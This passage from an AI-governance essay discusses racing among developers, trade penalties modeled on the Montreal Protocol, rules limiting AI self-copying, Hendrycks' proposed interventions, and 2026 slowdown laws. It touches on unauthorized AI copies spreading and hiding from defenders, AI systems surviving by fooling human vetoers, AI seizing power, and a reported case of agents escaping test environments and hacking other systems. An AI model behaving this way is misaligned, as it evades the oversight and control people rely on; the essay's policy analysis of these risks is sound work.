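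AI developers would find several of the principles hard to follow. Anyone who downloads a capable model can become a developer, so the group has no clear boundary. Companies can't easily see how carefully a rival tests its unreleased models. And penalties that start small are little use if the first serious offense could be a catastrophe.

Customers can also make restraint less of a disadvantage by paying for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's long-standing hope for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. This could work for faults that customers notice. But the essay concludes that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must also slow down, a significant concession from a leading supporter of the idea.

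### Taking away the advantage of careless groups

A country can also make carelessness less profitable for outsiders. In the earlier example where only North required checks and both countries shared the benefits, North's firms had a fitness of 11.5 and South's had 12.5. Suppose North charges a market-access fee to firms that don't check, and this lowers the fitness of South's firms by 1.5, to 11. The share of firms that check then rises from 50% to 51.1%. The share would rise with any fee that lowers the fitness of South's firms by more than 1, which is the amount by which checking lowers a firm's own fitness.

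The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a similar method. Its members agreed to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. To make joining cheaper, they also gave poorer countries extra time to comply, and richer members later set up a fund to help those countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

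Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the air, but outsiders can't measure how carefully a company tests its AI. The protocol is good evidence that trade rules can get reluctant countries to join, but weaker evidence that they would work for AI.

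Withholding market access also has limits as a form of pressure. It has little effect on an army, or on a company that uses its best model only to build the next one. Careless countries could trade with one another instead if their combined market were large enough.

### Limiting which AI systems spread

Other proposals apply to AI systems themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete central control over copying. They also want people to control what AI systems inherit and to change what selection favors.

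Imperfect defenses may be enough to stop a population of unauthorized copies from growing. Suppose each copy makes three more unless defenders find it first. If defenders find more than two thirds of the copies in time, the population shrinks. If each copy makes 100 more, they have to find more than 99%. Slowing down copying therefore makes imperfect defenses much more useful. A variant that hides better could still defeat them, but such variants have fewer chances to arise in a small, shrinking population.

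Rana and Singh want regulators to examine an AI agent together with the tools and services around it. They would check whether:

- it can start new copies of itself
- later versions keep its instructions, memories, tools or code
- something varies these features, such as retraining or merging models
- something decides which versions last, such as test scores, sales or avoiding detection
- it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or workplace systems.

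Developers of powerful agents would also keep records of each agent's ancestry. An agent couldn't buy cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke every variant. Before release, the agent would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

This is more practical than demanding complete control. But an ordinary office assistant with saved memories and a web browser already has several of the five properties, and Rana and Singh don't say which combinations are dangerous. They call for thresholds but offer mostly yes-or-no rules. Someone who downloads a model and ignores the rules also won't keep pedigree records.

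Hendrycks proposes three kinds of intervention: better objectives, internal constraints and institutions. Objectives determine what training rewards, and a badly chosen one can encourage harmful behavior. In his story, a Paris dog received a steak for pulling a child from the Seine, then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. To avoid rewarding one goal too strongly, an AI system could simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral views bargain over what it should do.

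Internal constraints are meant to work even when nobody is watching. An artificial conscience, for example, is a separate program that examines an AI system's proposed actions and blocks the immoral ones. Developers could also inspect a system's internal workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks doubts that honesty alone would be enough, because a system could honestly report that its plan was safe and be mistaken. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems spread.

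Harris suggests replacing human ratings with automated tests so that programs aren't rewarded for fooling people. He also suggests capping the reward, which would help selection remove faulty programs.

However, a person who talks to an AI system may notice a problem that no objective test measures. Developers could use test results to choose which systems get more computing power, and still let people veto those choices. But some systems might then survive by fooling the people who hold the veto.

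All these methods depend on developers being willing to use them. If a looser method produces more capable models, competition among developers will favor it.

### Moving decisions to a higher level

Hendrycks's third kind of intervention, institutions, includes regulation, international agreements and a "Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems that works with people to restrain any AI system trying to seize power. He compares the coalition to human groups that band together against a bully. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and would be disastrous if it turned against people.

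Many decisions don't need to be made at the global level. Waring and colleagues cite models in which competition between groups leads to sustainable use of a resource, provided each group controls its own territory. The case for international rules on AI is strongest where most of the harm would fall outside the country that could prevent it.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues name five capacities that societies need to escape traps: recognizing traps and setting goals, measuring progress and looking ahead, reorganizing institutions and innovating, preparing for surprises, and navigating conflict. The first four would help people choose a good remedy, but only the last deals directly with competition.

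Governments agreed on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, but a country that does nothing faces no penalty. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues think this could explain the slow progress. In climate talks, poorer countries see little short-term benefit in acting quickly if it slows their growth. Meanwhile, willing governments and companies can form coalitions that give others a reason to act.

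Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues also hope that people can unite around shared stories in which the Earth is a common friend and the hostility of outer space is a common enemy. Hendrycks similarly wants countries to treat dangerous AI as a common threat. A shared danger can help people cooperate, but countries may fear one another more than they fear the danger.

### Slowdowns, laws and a lawsuit in 2026

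In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* publicized a similar appeal to the companies, asking all leading developers to negotiate a common pace that outsiders can verify (text also published by the New York State Assembly, 2026).

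Such an agreement could change what each company gains by racing, but it might break competition law. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

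*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such a law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

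In an invented example, the first model takes 120 days to build, and each model helps build the next in half the time. Five models would take about 233 days. A required 60-day wait before work began on each successor would raise the total to about 473 days. The wait matters most in the later generations, when development would otherwise be fastest. But a company that waited alone would take about twice as long as a rival that didn't.

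Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days and delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In the example, a 14-day wait would bring the total to only 289 days. One would expect this difference if a company can manage a little restraint alone but wants the law to hold its rivals to any further restraint too. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. However, a leading company can delay more easily than one that is behind.

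The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. Reuters reported in December that six American companies had agreed, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Audits could make carelessness easier to see, but a company that finds them too expensive can leave the accord.

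*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer on December 4, describes three proposals in Congress. The FRONTIER Act began with sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

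The European Union already has binding powers. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the EU can punish carelessness only in releasing models, though some of the greatest dangers may arise during development.

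| Measure | Does it bind domestic rivals? | Does it bind foreign rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | No | No, though it asks for an international effort |
| Lawmakers' call for a common pace | Only companies that agree | Only companies that agree |
| Anthropic's own wait and delay | No | No |
| White House accord | No, it is voluntary | No |
| Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress | Yes, if they become law | They couldn't directly control training abroad |
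| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if they offer models in the EU |

Only the EU's law now binds foreign developers, and only those that want European customers. None of these measures could stop a developer in China from training a dangerous model for use at home. American rules could still reduce the danger from American companies, which build the most capable models. But if foreign rivals narrow the gap, such rules will be harder to keep without an international agreement.

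Different rules in different places also let governments copy what works. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes US states as laboratories trying out several approaches. It also warns that governments disagree about definitions and whom the rules should cover. These disagreements could leave gaps for careless developers.

### Objections

Slowing AI could delay medical and other benefits. Amodei takes this objection seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *Instrumental succession* (2026), a paper on how power may pass to AI, argues against unnecessary limits on AI capabilities, though it also calls for governments to regulate companies and states as well as their AI systems. A slowdown for the newest models needn't stop doctors from using existing ones, but it could delay discoveries that require stronger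 models. That loss is worth accepting only if companies use the extra time to make AI safer, and a waiting period with no required tests might achieve very little.

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules in its own favor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown could protect the leader's position, and a giant company can afford an expensive audit more easily than a new one can. These are good reasons to have independent regulators write the rules and to place lighter duties on small developers, but they don't show that the rules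 are unnecessary.

Rules that restrict copying would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled all AI replication could decide which companies, countries and political movements had access to capable AI. Governments can misuse narrower powers too. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to an October analysis by Lawfare. The Institute for Law & AI warns against using legally doubtful powers that weren't designed for advanced AI and give the company no due process. A clear law with a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but courts would find it hard to restrain a government that controlled every powerful AI system.

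Another problem with a global authority is that it would have no competitors. It would therefore have the same population structure problem it was supposed to solve. If a country regulates badly, others can avoid its mistakes, and its people and businesses may leave. Nobody could leave a global authority or see how a different one would have done.

The Montreal Protocol set common limits but let each country choose how to meet them, and its members repeatedly revised those limits on the advice of scientific panels. An AI treaty could likewise set a minimum standard and let national regulators try different ways of enforcing it. Countries could then learn from one another's methods, though they would still have only one chance to avoid an irreversible global disaster.
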